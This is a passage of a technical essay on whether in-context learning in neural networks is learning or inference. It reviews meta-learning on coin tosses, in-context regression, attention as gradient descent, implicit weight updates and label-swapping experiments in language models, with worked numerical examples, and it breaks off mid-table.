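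*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes the resulting Bayesian update as "amortized (or pre-computed)". Training takes a lot of computation, but each later prediction needs only the usual pass through the network. Meta-learning researchers call this learning to learn, though in the terms used by the paper on handwritten digits it would be learning to infer.

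The argument shows which predictions training rewards, but not that a particular network will learn to make them. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) state in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* that some setting of the network's weights must produce the Bayesian predictions, and that training must reach that setting. They also prove that a network without memory generally can't make these predictions, however powerful it is, because the right prediction depends on the earlier tosses. A recurrent network can summarise those tosses in its activity, and a transformer has the whole sequence in its context.

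### Counting heads inside a network

Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten coin tosses, with a different unknown bias for each sequence. As de Finetti's theorem suggests, an ideal predictor needs only the numbers of heads and tails, so its possible states form a grid with one point for each pair of counts.

The network's activity, plotted along its two main directions of variation, formed a very similar grid. Each toss moved the activity to a neighbouring point, while the weights stayed fixed. The network therefore counts as learning the coin's bias under the parameter-state criterion, but only as inferring it under the storage criterion.

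Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested this more systematically in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020). They trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four tasks that involved choosing between two options for rewards. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the best Bayesian programs. To compare their internal workings, Mikulik and colleagues gave a network and a program the same observations and trained another network to translate one's states into the other's.

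Translating from the networks to the program worked well, but the reverse was not always accurate, probably because the networks stored more information than they needed. For example, the sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave the program in the same state but may leave a network in different ones. So a network can predict almost perfectly without reducing its history to counts of heads and tails.

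In the reward tasks, the states of untrained networks were often about as easy to match as those of trained networks, so a good translation is not enough to show that training created a Bayesian representation. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network responds differently to every history and so happens to record all of it. The stronger evidence is that the trained networks also produced the right outputs and different training runs converged on the same behaviour.

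Genewein and colleagues then trained recurrent networks and transformers on tosses of coins whose bias changed abruptly at unmarked points. To predict the tosses optimally, a network must estimate when the bias last changed and what it is now. On sequences of 256 tosses, the best networks of nearly every type predicted almost as well as exact Bayesian algorithms. They had also learned the timing of changes in their training data, and lost some accuracy when changes followed a different pattern. On sequences much longer than those in training, their predictions got worse relative to the exact algorithm.

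The same kinds of network can therefore predict the tosses in both coin games, using fixed weights and changing activity. Since both games can be played by the same kinds of network, if only the game without swaps involves learning, the difference must come from the assumptions behind the predictions.

### Loss that falls as the context grows

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, avoid having to choose between the two games. They define in-context learning as a fall in a network's prediction loss as it receives more context. The lowest possible average loss on item $\ell$ of a sequence is

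$$h_\ell = -\big\langle \log Q(x_\ell \mid x_1, \dots, x_{\ell-1}) \big\rangle$$

where $Q$ is the true probability under the source of the data and the brackets denote an average over sequences. If the source's statistics don't depend on the position in the sequence, $h_\ell$ can never rise as $\ell$ grows, because an ideal predictor can ignore extra context that doesn't help. A network that minimises its training loss must therefore improve with context whenever the context is informative.

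The table gives the lowest possible average loss, in bits, for the two coin games. A prediction of 50% has a loss of 1 bit.

| Tosses seen | Loss without swaps | Loss with possible swaps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Very many | 0.72 | 0.91 |

Both games count as in-context learning by this definition, although the possibility of a swap leaves less to gain from further tosses.

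Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from several simple sources and compared their losses with the theoretical minimum at each position. The losses approached these minimums as training progressed. For a single coin with a known bias, context doesn't help, so there is no in-context learning. Another source never produces the digit 1 twice in a row, and the loss reaches its minimum after a single digit.

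The second example shows how broad the definition is. A network that sees a 1 and predicts a 0 is using a fact it learned in training, much as a reader expects a "u" after a "q". Zhao warned in his monograph that mere dependence on the input would not deserve a special name, and this case is close to mere dependence. The definition usefully makes in-context learning measurable, but it doesn't separate learning from inference.

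Riechers and colleagues find the richest in-context learning with non-ergodic data. A source is ergodic if almost every sequence it produces has the same long-run statistics. The game without swaps is non-ergodic because each sequence uses one coin throughout and approaches either 80% or 20% heads. With swaps, every long sequence approaches 50% heads, so the source is ergodic.

They argue that text from the internet is non-ergodic in much the same way. One of their artificial sources produces some texts about Mr Dursley from the Harry Potter books and others about Mr Wonka from *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*. Once either name has appeared, the kind of text is clear, and the loss on later names drops sharply. Other differences, such as an author's attitude, may take many words to identify.

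If the source has very many coins, with biases spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average excess loss after $\ell$ tosses is about $1/(2\ell)$ in natural-log units. More context can still make predictions worse for a particular coin. When a network trained on many biased coins received tosses from a fair one, its loss rose at first, because the first few tosses made a biased coin look more likely.

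### Ergodicity as the dividing line

Riechers and colleagues count both ergodic and non-ergodic cases, but someone could use ergodicity to separate learning from inference. Learning would mean working out which permanent source a sequence comes from, and inference would mean tracking something that changes within the sequence. This would give the intuitive answer for both coin games. The boundary would also be sharp in theory, since any positive probability of a swap makes the two-coin source ergodic.

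The sharpness helps little with a short context, as with a very small drift in the accent. If the swap probability is 0.0001, only about 1% of 100-toss sequences contain a swap. After heads, heads, tails, the ideal predictor gives heads a probability of 0.6798, compared with 0.6800 if swaps are impossible.

Ergodicity is also a property of the data source and depends on how much data we treat as one sequence, just as the status of the accent depended on whether the model covered a conversation or a lifetime. If each document keeps to one topic, the source is non-ergodic when we treat each document as its own sequence, but ergodic when we join millions of independently chosen documents end to end. A network could make the same predictions within each document in both cases.

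One could reply that the criterion should apply to the assumptions the network acquired in training, rather than to the data it is currently reading. These assumptions do affect behaviour. After 20 heads in a row, an ideal predictor that assumes no swaps assigns the two coins equal probability again only after 20 tails in a row. One that assumes swaps with a probability of 0.1 assigns the other coin a higher probability after only two tails.

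*Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) reports that transformers can carry over the assumption that a source is fixed. Feder and Urbanke first trained a small transformer on the 80% and 20% coins without swaps, and its predictions closely followed the Bayesian ones. On tosses from these coins, it beat a transformer trained on coins of every bias by 2.293 bits over 256 predictions, close to the 2.290-bit difference between the corresponding Bayesian predictors.

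In another experiment, the researchers trained transformers on sequences of symbol pairs, in which each half of the pair followed its own random rule. The rules stayed fixed within each training sequence, but in the test the researchers replaced both after 256 symbols. A Bayesian predictor that assumes fixed rules keeps counting the old evidence, and the transformer adapted in the same way. At 1,024 symbols, the change was still adding 0.350 bits of loss per prediction, compared with a predicted 0.345.

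A sudden change in the source can therefore reveal whether a network behaves as though its source is fixed. This is more informative than knowing whether the source is ergodic. But it doesn't give a sharp line, because a network trained on short sequences with very rare swaps may be practically identical to one trained without any. Feder and Urbanke also caution that a matching loss doesn't show that a transformer computes a posterior.

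### Slow units that carry a prior

The timescale criterion can divide learning from inference without any change in the weights if a network has both fast and slow activity. Ichikawa and Kaneko (2022), in *Bayesian Inference Is Facilitated by Modular Neural Networks with Different Time Scales*, trained a recurrent network to estimate a quantity from noisy signals. The quantity took a new value at every step, drawn from a bell curve that itself had a 3% chance of changing at each step.

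As in a Kalman filter, the ideal estimate lies between the prior average (here, the curve's average) and the signal, and the variances determine how close it is to each. The network wasn't told the curve's average or variance, so it had to estimate them from earlier signals.

The network had 150 fast units, which received the signals and produced the estimates, and 50 slow units, which were connected only to the fast ones. It was most accurate when the slow units replaced about 10% to 20% of their activity at each step. The researchers tested where the network stored its information about the curve by setting one group of units to a state produced by a different curve and measuring how much the estimate changed. This showed that the slow units carried the prior. A similar division emerged when the researchers started from a uniform network and let training adjust the speed of each unit.

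The fast units estimate the current value, and the slow units estimate the curve. Both are inference under the storage criterion, because the weights stayed fixed after training. Both are also inference under the parameter-state criterion, because the curve can change during a sequence, which makes its average and variance hidden states. The split still resembles the usual division on a smaller scale, with inference in the fast units and learning in the slow ones.

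When the curve changed, the network with slow units adjusted faster than one whose units all ran at the same speed, which suggests that slow activity need not mean slow adaptation. A unit that changes gradually can help the rest of the network distinguish a real change from noise.

### A matrix in the weights and proportions in the activity

In the coin experiments, the network's weights store what all the sequences have in common, and its activity represents what is particular to the current one. D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, designed a task that makes this split explicit. Each new symbol depends on one of the last few symbols, chosen at random. A fixed matrix gives the probability of every symbol after every other symbol, and it is the same in all sequences. The proportions in which the earlier positions are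 chosen differ between sequences but stay constant within each one. (The paper calls these proportions "mixture weights", but they are not weights of the network.)

With proportions $\lambda_g$ and matrix $\pi$, the probability of the next symbol is

$$P(y_t \mid \text{earlier symbols}) = \sum_g \lambda_g\, \pi(y_{t-g},\, y_t)$$

where $g$ is the number of places back. A trained transformer can store $\pi$ in its weights, but it has to estimate the proportions from the context.

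D'Angelo and Flammarion describe a three-layer transformer that does this. For each symbol so far, the first layer computes how likely each earlier position is to have produced it. Suppose a symbol has a probability of 0.6 after the symbol one place back and 0.2 after the symbol two places back. If these are the only options and were equally likely beforehand, the nearer one gets a probability of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. The second layer averages these probabilities over the sequence. The third turns the averages into estimated proportions and uses them to weight the earlier symbols in the prediction.

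This amounts to one step of mirror descent, an optimisation method suited to quantities that must stay positive and sum to 1. It also closely resembles a round of expectation-maximisation, because the first layer infers a hidden state for each symbol, as in the E step, and the later layers revise parameters shared by the whole sequence, as in the M step. In textbook terms, a single pass through a frozen network therefore contains both inference and learning, although all of it counts as inference under the storage criterion.

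Transformers trained from scratch closely matched this design in their predictions, attention patterns and stored matrix. The evidence comes from simplified transformers on an artificial task, so it doesn't establish that language models work this way. The single step also only approximates the Bayesian answer, and the paper proves that the approximation is close when the context contains little evidence. With longer sequences, a few more steps help, and deeper transformers performed about as well as several steps of mirror descent. Running the optimisation to convergence would be worse than stopping early, because it would give the best-fitting proportions instead of their posterior average.

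## A frozen transformer that fits a line to examples

In most of these experiments, the test sequences came from the same kind of source as the training data. Researchers often use regression to test whether a frozen network can handle something its training left out, because the best possible predictions under different priors have simple formulas.

Each training sequence consists of pairs of numbers, $x$ and $y$, where $y$ is $x$ times a slope plus random noise. Each sequence has its own slope. The transformer has to predict each $y$ from its $x$ and the earlier pairs. After training it on many such sequences, the researchers freeze its weights and show it pairs generated with a new slope.

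### Two slopes or a whole range

Suppose half the training sequences had a slope of 1 and half had a slope of 3, and the noise has a variance of 1. The new context contains the pairs (1, 2.5) and (2, 5), which lie exactly on a line with a slope of 2.5.

A Bayesian who is certain that the slope is 1 or 3 compares how badly each one misses. A slope of 1 misses by 1.5 and 3, and a slope of 3 misses by 0.5 and 1, so the odds in favour of 3 are

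$$\exp\left(\frac{1.5^2 + 3^2}{2} - \frac{0.5^2 + 1^2}{2}\right) = e^5 \approx 148$$

The slope of 3 gets a probability of 99.3%, and the average of the two slopes, in proportion to their probabilities, is about 2.99.

A Bayesian whose prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 10 allows for every slope. Their estimate is

$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sum x_i^2 + 1/10} = \frac{12.5}{5.1} \approx 2.45$$

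The 1/10 is the noise variance divided by the prior variance, and it pulls the estimate slightly towards 0. Statisticians call this method ridge regression. A Kalman filter without drift gives the same answer when it processes the pairs one at a time.

| Pairs in the context | Estimate if the slope must be 1 or 3 | Estimate with the normal prior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| (1, 2.5) | 2.46 | 2.27 |
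| (1, 2.5), (2, 5) | 2.99 | 2.45 |
| (1, 2.5), (2, 5), (3, 7.5) | 3.00 | 2.48 |

The first Bayesian happens to come very close to 2.5 after one pair, but more pairs only make them surer of a wrong slope. With two or more pairs, only the second Bayesian comes near 2.5.

As with the coin's bias, a frozen network that imitated either Bayesian would be learning by the parameter-state criterion and inferring by the storage criterion. On a strict hypothesis-space criterion, neither Bayesian learns. The first can only pick a slope from training, and although the second is not limited to those slopes, its prior included 2.5 from the start.

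### How many tasks it takes

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of which Bayesian predictor transformers resemble. Their inputs had eight dimensions, so each task was a list of eight slopes, drawn from a standard normal distribution. A sequence contained up to 16 examples. Before training, they fixed a pool of tasks, and every training sequence used a task from the pool with fresh inputs and noise. They varied the pool's size up to about a million tasks but kept the standard training run at 128 million sequences.

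When the pool held up to about 64 tasks, the frozen network behaved like a Bayesian limited to those tasks. It did about as well as possible on tasks from the pool and badly on new ones. With larger pools, it did better than that Bayesian on new tasks, and as the pool kept growing, it came close to ridge regression.

To see whether the change was sharp, the researchers trained each network on more sequences from the same pool. With pools of 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, the extra training made the network more like the first Bayesian. With 32,768 tasks or more, it made the network more like ridge regression, even though the first Bayesian's predictions minimise the training loss. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training it for four times as long did not move the threshold.

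A pool of 32,768 tasks is too small to stand in for the whole normal distribution in eight dimensions, so a Bayesian limited to that pool still does clearly worse on new tasks than ridge regression. The researchers also tested the network on tasks midway between two from the pool, much like the slope of 2.5 between 1 and 3. With 32 tasks in the pool, the network did as badly on these as the Bayesian limited to the pool, and with 32,768 it did as well as ridge regression.

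Raventós and colleagues called this behaviour "non-Bayesian" because the network departs from the correct posterior for the tasks it was trained on, which raises its training loss.

### Why the networks don't memorise

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the same behaviour as a trade-off. They call the two Bayesians the memorising and generalising predictors. The memorising predictor nearly always has the lower loss on training tasks, but it is usually more complex, because it has to include a list of them. If training favours simple solutions, the log odds of memorising over generalising are

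$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K^{\beta}$$

Here $N$ is the amount of training, $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is, and $\Delta K^\beta$ is a penalty for its extra complexity. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs, and fitted the constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the networks' predictions.

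Early in training, the complexity penalty dominates and the network generalises. As training continues, the difference in loss counts for more and the network may start to memorise. A larger pool delays memorisation because it lengthens the list and reduces its advantage.

According to this account, the network's output is an average of the two predictors, weighted by these odds. At even odds, the network in our example would estimate a slope of about 2.72. The model fitted transformers' predictions closely in regression, with an average $R^2$ of 0.97, but less well in some classification tasks. In three settings, the researchers had to multiply the estimated size of the generalising predictor by five to get a good fit, so their measure of complexity does not always work without adjustment.

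Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute that networks above the threshold only ever get closer to ridge regression. After 100,000 steps, their networks trained on 256 or 512 regression tasks still generalised well. The networks' predictions had been moving closer to both ridge regression and the memorising predictor, but faster towards the memorising one, so the researchers suspect that the networks would eventually memorise. However, the earlier study used far more tasks (32,768), and under the researchers' own formula, networks might never memorise when the two predictors nearly agree.

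There may be two thresholds. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before, according to one of a fixed set of rules. Below the first threshold, the networks memorised the rules without ever generalising fully. Just above it, they generalised for a while and then memorised. The generalising period got longer as the number of rules approached a second threshold, roughly quadrupling each time the gap halved. Gibson and colleagues suggest that beyond the second threshold the network can't store the rules reliably and generalises for good. If regression works the same way, Wurgaft and colleagues may be right about pools between the thresholds and Raventós and colleagues about larger ones.

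Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, offer a more recent explanation that doesn't involve competing solutions. They studied the same regression task with kernel regression, which predicts by comparing a new input with the training inputs using a fixed measure of similarity. As the training set grows, this method first picks up the average of the training tasks, then roughly their spread, and later the finer details that identify individual tasks. It generalises best in the middle stage.

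We can see why in the example. The slopes 1 and 3 have a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. Someone who remembered only these two facts, and used a normal prior to match, would estimate

$$\frac{2 + 12.5}{1 + 5} \approx 2.42$$

This is much closer to 2.5 than to the 2.99 that someone who remembers the slopes exactly would give. The model then generalises because it has memorised too little. Turnbull and Simon found that they could substantially delay memorising in transformers too, by removing the finer statistical details from the training tasks without changing their number. They conclude that the number of tasks matters less than how closely the tasks resemble a normal distribution.

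### Beyond the prior, or under a broader one

If "prior" means the slopes the network was trained on, a network that estimates a slope of 2.45 has gone beyond its prior. If it means whatever prior would make the network's predictions correct, the network is doing ordinary inference under a broader prior. Wurgaft and colleagues prefer the second description and say that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions.

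The broader prior is a useful description only if we can learn something new about the network from it. It does make a risky prediction about extreme tasks. Given the pairs (1, 20) and (2, 40), ridge regression would estimate a slope of 19.6, although its prior makes such a slope extremely unlikely. Transformers often fail tests of this kind. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, cite several studies in which networks extrapolated beyond their training distribution only to a limited extent. So a normal prior may describe a network well for ordinary slopes and badly for extreme ones.

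The title of Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, seems to promise a decision. Their starting point is that the average squared error of any predictor has two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{distance from the Bayesian prediction} + \text{posterior variance}$$

The second part is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect Bayesian. With the normal prior and our two pairs, the slope has a posterior variance of 1/5.1, or about 0.2, and no network's average error in the slope can be lower. The first part depends on the network. Wakayama and Suzuki prove that this part shrinks as the training sequences become longer and more numerous, for a simplified transformer that attends equally to every example.

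In their proof, the test tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, so "Bayesian" means optimal for that distribution. The first Bayesian is optimal if all slopes are 1 or 3, and the second is optimal if slopes follow a normal distribution. We can't infer from the proof which one a network will resemble when it faces a new task after training on a limited pool. As with the coin tosses, predictions close to a Bayesian's don't show that the network represents a posterior.

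Other networks do output a posterior. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on artificial datasets paired with the hidden quantities that generated them. Given a new dataset as context, the frozen network produces samples from the posterior over those quantities. On several common statistical models, the samples were very similar to those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard but slower method. Reuter and colleagues describe this as both in-context learning and amortised inference. By the strict definition in *Supervised structure learning*, such a network is learning whenever the hidden quantities are parameters, even though its weights are frozen.

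The regression experiments involve two changes. First, the network shifts from memorising to generalising during training, as its weights change. In the account by Wurgaft and colleagues, the proportions of the two predictors depend only on training, so reading a context doesn't alter them. Second, the estimated slope changes from 0 to 2.45 as the frozen network receives the pairs. Only the first change broadens the prior, and nobody disputes that it is learning.

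The threshold still matters to the dispute about the second change. Some researchers have argued that examples in the context only help a network find a task it was trained on. That describes the networks trained on 64 tasks well, but it can't explain those that fit new tasks as well as ridge regression does. Those networks calculate an answer from the examples, and the remaining disagreement is over what to call the calculation.

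### Gradient descent inside attention

One reason to call fitting a line this way learning is that attention can carry out gradient descent, the algorithm engineers use for training. In 2023 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed how to set the weights of a simplified attention layer so that it performs one step of gradient descent on the examples in its context. They also found that such layers learn similar updates when trained on regression.

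Gradient descent repeatedly changes the slope $w$ a little in the direction that reduces the squared error. Starting from a slope of 0, one step at a learning rate of 0.1 gives

$$w = 0.1 \sum x_i y_i = 0.1 \times (1 \times 2.5 + 2 \times 5) = 1.25$$

For a new input of 3, this slope predicts 3.75. The attention layer reaches the same number by a different route. It multiplies the new input by the input of each example, scales the result by 0.1, and uses it to decide how heavily that example's $y$ should count:

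$$0.1 \times (3 \times 1) \times 2.5 + 0.1 \times (3 \times 2) \times 5 = 3.75$$

The layer has behaved as if it had learned a slope of 1.25, but it never needed to calculate that number. Further layers can take further steps, which move the slope to 1.88, then 2.19, and gradually to 2.5. (For these two inputs, a single step at a rate of 1/5.1 would give exactly the ridge estimate of 2.45.)

These constructions show what attention can do with suitable weights. Raventós and colleagues cautioned that more experiments would be needed to show that trained transformers match them.

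Other researchers describe the same task as inference. In Raj and Reddy (2026), *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, the slopes are a latent variable, and each layer gathers statistics from the examples to narrow down their values. For a normal prior, several layers have no advantage over one if both can pass on the same total amount of information, because the remaining uncertainty depends on the inputs and not on the $y$ values. After pairs with inputs 1 and 2, the posterior variance of our slope is 1/5.1 whatever the two $y$ values are, so looking at some of them before deciding what to measure next doesn't help. Depth helps with some other priors, such as a tree-structured one, where early results determine which branch to examine.

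### An equivalent change in the weights

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that running a transformer with a context gives the same output as running it without the context but with altered weights.

In each block of a transformer, the output of the attention layer goes into a small network that begins by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, $W$. Let $a$ be the attention output for a query on its own, and $a_C$ the output for the same query with the context. The context changes the result of the multiplication from $Wa$ to $Wa_C$. The smallest change in $W$ that would have the same effect is

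$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

For a two-dimensional example, let $W$ be the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. Suppose that attention gives $a = (1, 1)$ without the context and $a_C = (2, 1)$ with it. The difference is $(1, 0)$, and the squared length of $a$ is 2, so

$$\Delta W = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

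$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = Wa_C$$

Everything later in the block receives the same input either way. The result extends to full transformers with many blocks, but one of the constants that each block adds must also change. When Dherin and colleagues tested this on a ten-layer transformer trained on regression, the two ways of running it agreed to about six decimal places.

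The weight update $\Delta W$ in the theorem only describes the effect of the context. The computer never calculates it when it runs the network, and the real weights stay the same.

The update also depends on the query. Suppose a second query gives $a = (1, -1)$ without the context and $(2, -1)$ with it. The first query's $\Delta W$ has no effect here, because $\Delta W$ multiplied by $(1, -1)$ is zero, so the second query needs its own update, with 0.5 and −0.5 in the top row. In general, no single change in $W$ reproduces the context's effect exactly for every query, whereas ordinary training produces one set of weights for all queries.

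As a context gets longer, the update changes with each added token, and Dherin and colleagues write this sequence as a form of gradient descent. They acknowledge that this follows from algebra alone, because any sequence of changes can take that form. For example, if a weight goes from 1 to 4 and then to 2, we can choose a loss afterwards to fit each step, $-3w$ for the first and $2w$ for the second, with a learning rate of 1.

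There is some evidence that the steps are more meaningful in a trained network. For the simplified attention layer with suitable weights, the loss is the usual squared error, as in the construction by von Oswald and colleagues. In a transformer trained on regression, the implicit updates pointed in similar directions to the updates from training it on the examples, and reduced the test loss similarly. But this evidence concerns what the network had learned to do with examples, while the theorem holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network.

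That makes it hard to use the theorem to argue that frozen networks count as learning under the storage criterion. Taken literally, the criterion requires connection strengths to change, and in a frozen network they don't. If we relaxed it to include any effect equivalent to a change in connection strengths, even an untrained network would count as learning from every prompt that altered its output, and the criterion would no longer separate learning from inference.

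The theorem makes the storage criterion look less important, because we couldn't tell from the output for a single query whether someone had supplied a context or altered the weights. With many queries we could in principle tell, since one fixed alteration will usually produce the wrong output for some of them.

Even this difference can become small. Dherin and colleagues took a transformer with a single block, calculated the updates for up to 100 queries with the same context, and found the one fixed update that fitted them best. As they used more queries, the altered network's predictions without the context approached the original network's predictions with it, including on queries left out of the fit. Installing this update and deleting the examples counts as learning by both the storage and retention criteria, because the changed connection strengths outlast the context. Yet the original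 network makes almost the same predictions when the examples stay in the context, and by the storage criterion it is only inferring.

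## A large language model given examples in its prompt

The transformers that fitted lines were trained only on sequences of examples. GPT-3, the language model that made in-context learning famous in 2020, was trained on ordinary text. Nobody set out to teach it to learn from examples, but it could still learn many tasks from a few examples in its prompt.

### A concept behind each document

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, tried to explain how a language model uses the examples in its prompt. In one of their examples, the prompt gives "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish" as the next word.

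They suppose that every training document has a latent concept, such as the format of a short biography, which usually goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the rest of a document, the model has to work out its concept from the text so far. It then treats a prompt in the same way:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{concept}} P(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\,P(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})$$

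Prompts don't look much like training documents. A biography that says Einstein was German would normally go on to his occupation, not to Gandhi. Suppose each line multiplies the odds of the right concept over its rival by 10, but each unnatural jump between lines divides them by 4. The odds then rise 2.5-fold per line, and five lines turn even odds into about 98 to 1. If each jump divided the odds by 20, they would halve with every line. Xie and colleagues prove that the model's answers become as accurate as possible with enough examples, provided the evidence in each example outweighs the mismatch.

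The proof assumes that the model has matched its training distribution exactly. In experiments with small networks and artificial documents, accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. Larger networks also did better than smaller ones with the same training loss, which the theory doesn't explain.

In this account, the concept is a parameter because it stays fixed throughout a document, while the hidden states it governs change from word to word. Reading a prompt therefore includes learning under the parameter-state criterion, although the paper's title calls it inference. It is only inference under the hypothesis-space criterion, because the proof assumes that training had already supplied the right concept.

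Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, reach a similar conclusion about models trained on a mixture of latent tasks. In their setting, in-context learning is "more about identifying the task than about learning it". But they also prove that a frozen model can learn these tasks efficiently from a prompt, so they don't seem to mean that no learning takes place.

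Bayesian learning consists of conditioning. The listener who works out a stranger's accent conditions on the stranger's words, and the agent that counts how often hawks are large conditions on the hawks it observes. This is a problem for a stronger reading, on which true learning ended with training and the model merely conditions on its prompt.

### Training text and prompt as one body of evidence

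If both are conditioning, perhaps there was never a boundary to find. On this view, the training text and the prompt are simply earlier and later evidence. For an exact Bayesian with training data $D$, a prompt $c$ and an unknown $\theta$ that explains both,

$$P(\theta \mid D, c) \propto P(c \mid \theta)\,P(D \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

and $D$ and $c$ play the same role. The Kalman filter without drift ended at 1.5 after three readings of 2, and it would make no difference if we called the first two readings "training" and the third a "prompt". A single function would take the prior, the training data and the prompt, and return the output.

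Even an exact Bayesian might treat training examples and prompt examples differently. Its generative model could include both facts about documents in general and a concept for each document. Five biographies in the training text would then slightly raise the probability that any document is a biography, while five biographical lines in a prompt would make it nearly certain that the current document is biographical but hardly affect expectations about other documents.

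A more serious problem is that training does not in general compute a posterior. In the regression example, gradient descent moved the slope at every step, although it used the same two pairs each time. A posterior doesn't change when someone rereads the same evidence. Training can match a posterior average, as it did when a single step of exactly the right size reached the Bayesian estimate, but this depends on the step size and on when training stops. Training also leaves one value for the slope, with no record of the uncertainty around it.

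Because a computer carries out every step, a single function maps the prior, data and prompt to the output. But this doesn't show that the function handles all its evidence by the same rule.

In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 8B pairs of whole numbers below 100, each labelled "Baz" or "Rud" according to which side of a straight line the pair fell on. In one condition, they put the examples in the prompt. In the other, they fine-tuned the model (trained its weights further) on the same examples in the same order.

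With up to 200 examples per label, the model was about as accurate on new pairs when the examples were in its prompt as when it was fine-tuned on them, but it made different errors. With the examples in its prompt, it leaned more towards rules that compared the two numbers, and it tended to extend a label to other pairs that shared a number with an example. The fine-tuned model was more confident, and its internal activity came to reflect little besides the label. In one test, where the labels in the prompt strictly alternated, the prompted model gave every new pair the same label whatever its numbers, apparently because it was continuing the pattern.

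These differences suggest that the model doesn't use one rule for both kinds of evidence. But they can't rule out every Bayesian account, because a Bayesian learner with a separate concept for each document would also treat a prompt differently from training data. The results of fine-tuning also depend on settings the researchers had to choose.

### Ordinary labels, swapped labels and numbers

Some prompts require more than recognising a familiar task. Suppose a prompt contains labelled film reviews, followed by a positive review with no label. The table shows what a model would answer if it only recognised the task, and what it would answer if it learned how the labels match the reviews.

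| Labels in the prompt | Only recognises the task | Learns the pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Good is "positive", bad is "negative" | "positive" | "positive" |
| Good is "negative", bad is "positive" | "positive" | "negative" |
| Good is "7", bad is "4" | A guess | "7" |

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call these abilities task recognition and task learning. They define task recognition as using the reviews and the labels but not how they are paired. To isolate task recognition, they assigned the ordinary labels at random, so the pairing contained nothing to learn. To isolate task learning, they replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols.

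One study tested the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families of models on 16 classification datasets. With eight randomly labelled examples, even models with 350 million weights beat chance, by about 10 percentage points for GPT-3 and 5 for OPT. Larger models and more examples improved on this only a little. When arbitrary labels, such as numbers, replaced the ordinary ones, small models gained little from extra examples, but large ones improved steadily. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with numbers as with the ordinary labels.

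The two abilities seem to develop differently. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that they compete during training, and that models in which they competed more tended to be worse at in-context learning. The distinction between them also resembles the one between apparent and proper learning in people's reaching movements.

But Pan and colleagues acknowledge that task learning could be an advanced form of task recognition. A model trained on many arbitrary codes might treat "good is 7" and "good is 4" as two familiar tasks and use the examples to choose between them. The dispute about spare columns raised the same issue. With two labels there are only two codes, so training could easily have covered both. For the whole alphabet, there are about $4 \times 10^{26}$ letter-substitution codes, counting those that leave some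 letters unchanged. Training could not have covered them all, although a compact prior could still give each one some probability.

### Odds that grow with the examples

Swapped labels fit this description if we treat them as a concept that starts with a low probability. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, built a model of this kind. It also covers activation steering, in which researchers push a network towards some behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activity. After $N$ examples, the log odds of the target concept are

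$$b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a m$$

Here $b$ is the prior odds, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ determine how the evidence builds up, and $a m$ is the effect of steering with strength $m$. The table gives the probability of the target behaviour for the illustrative values $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 1/2$.

| Examples | No steering | Steering adds 2 to the log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 12% |
| 4 | 12% | 50% |
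| 16 | 50% | 88% |
| 36 | 88% | 98% |

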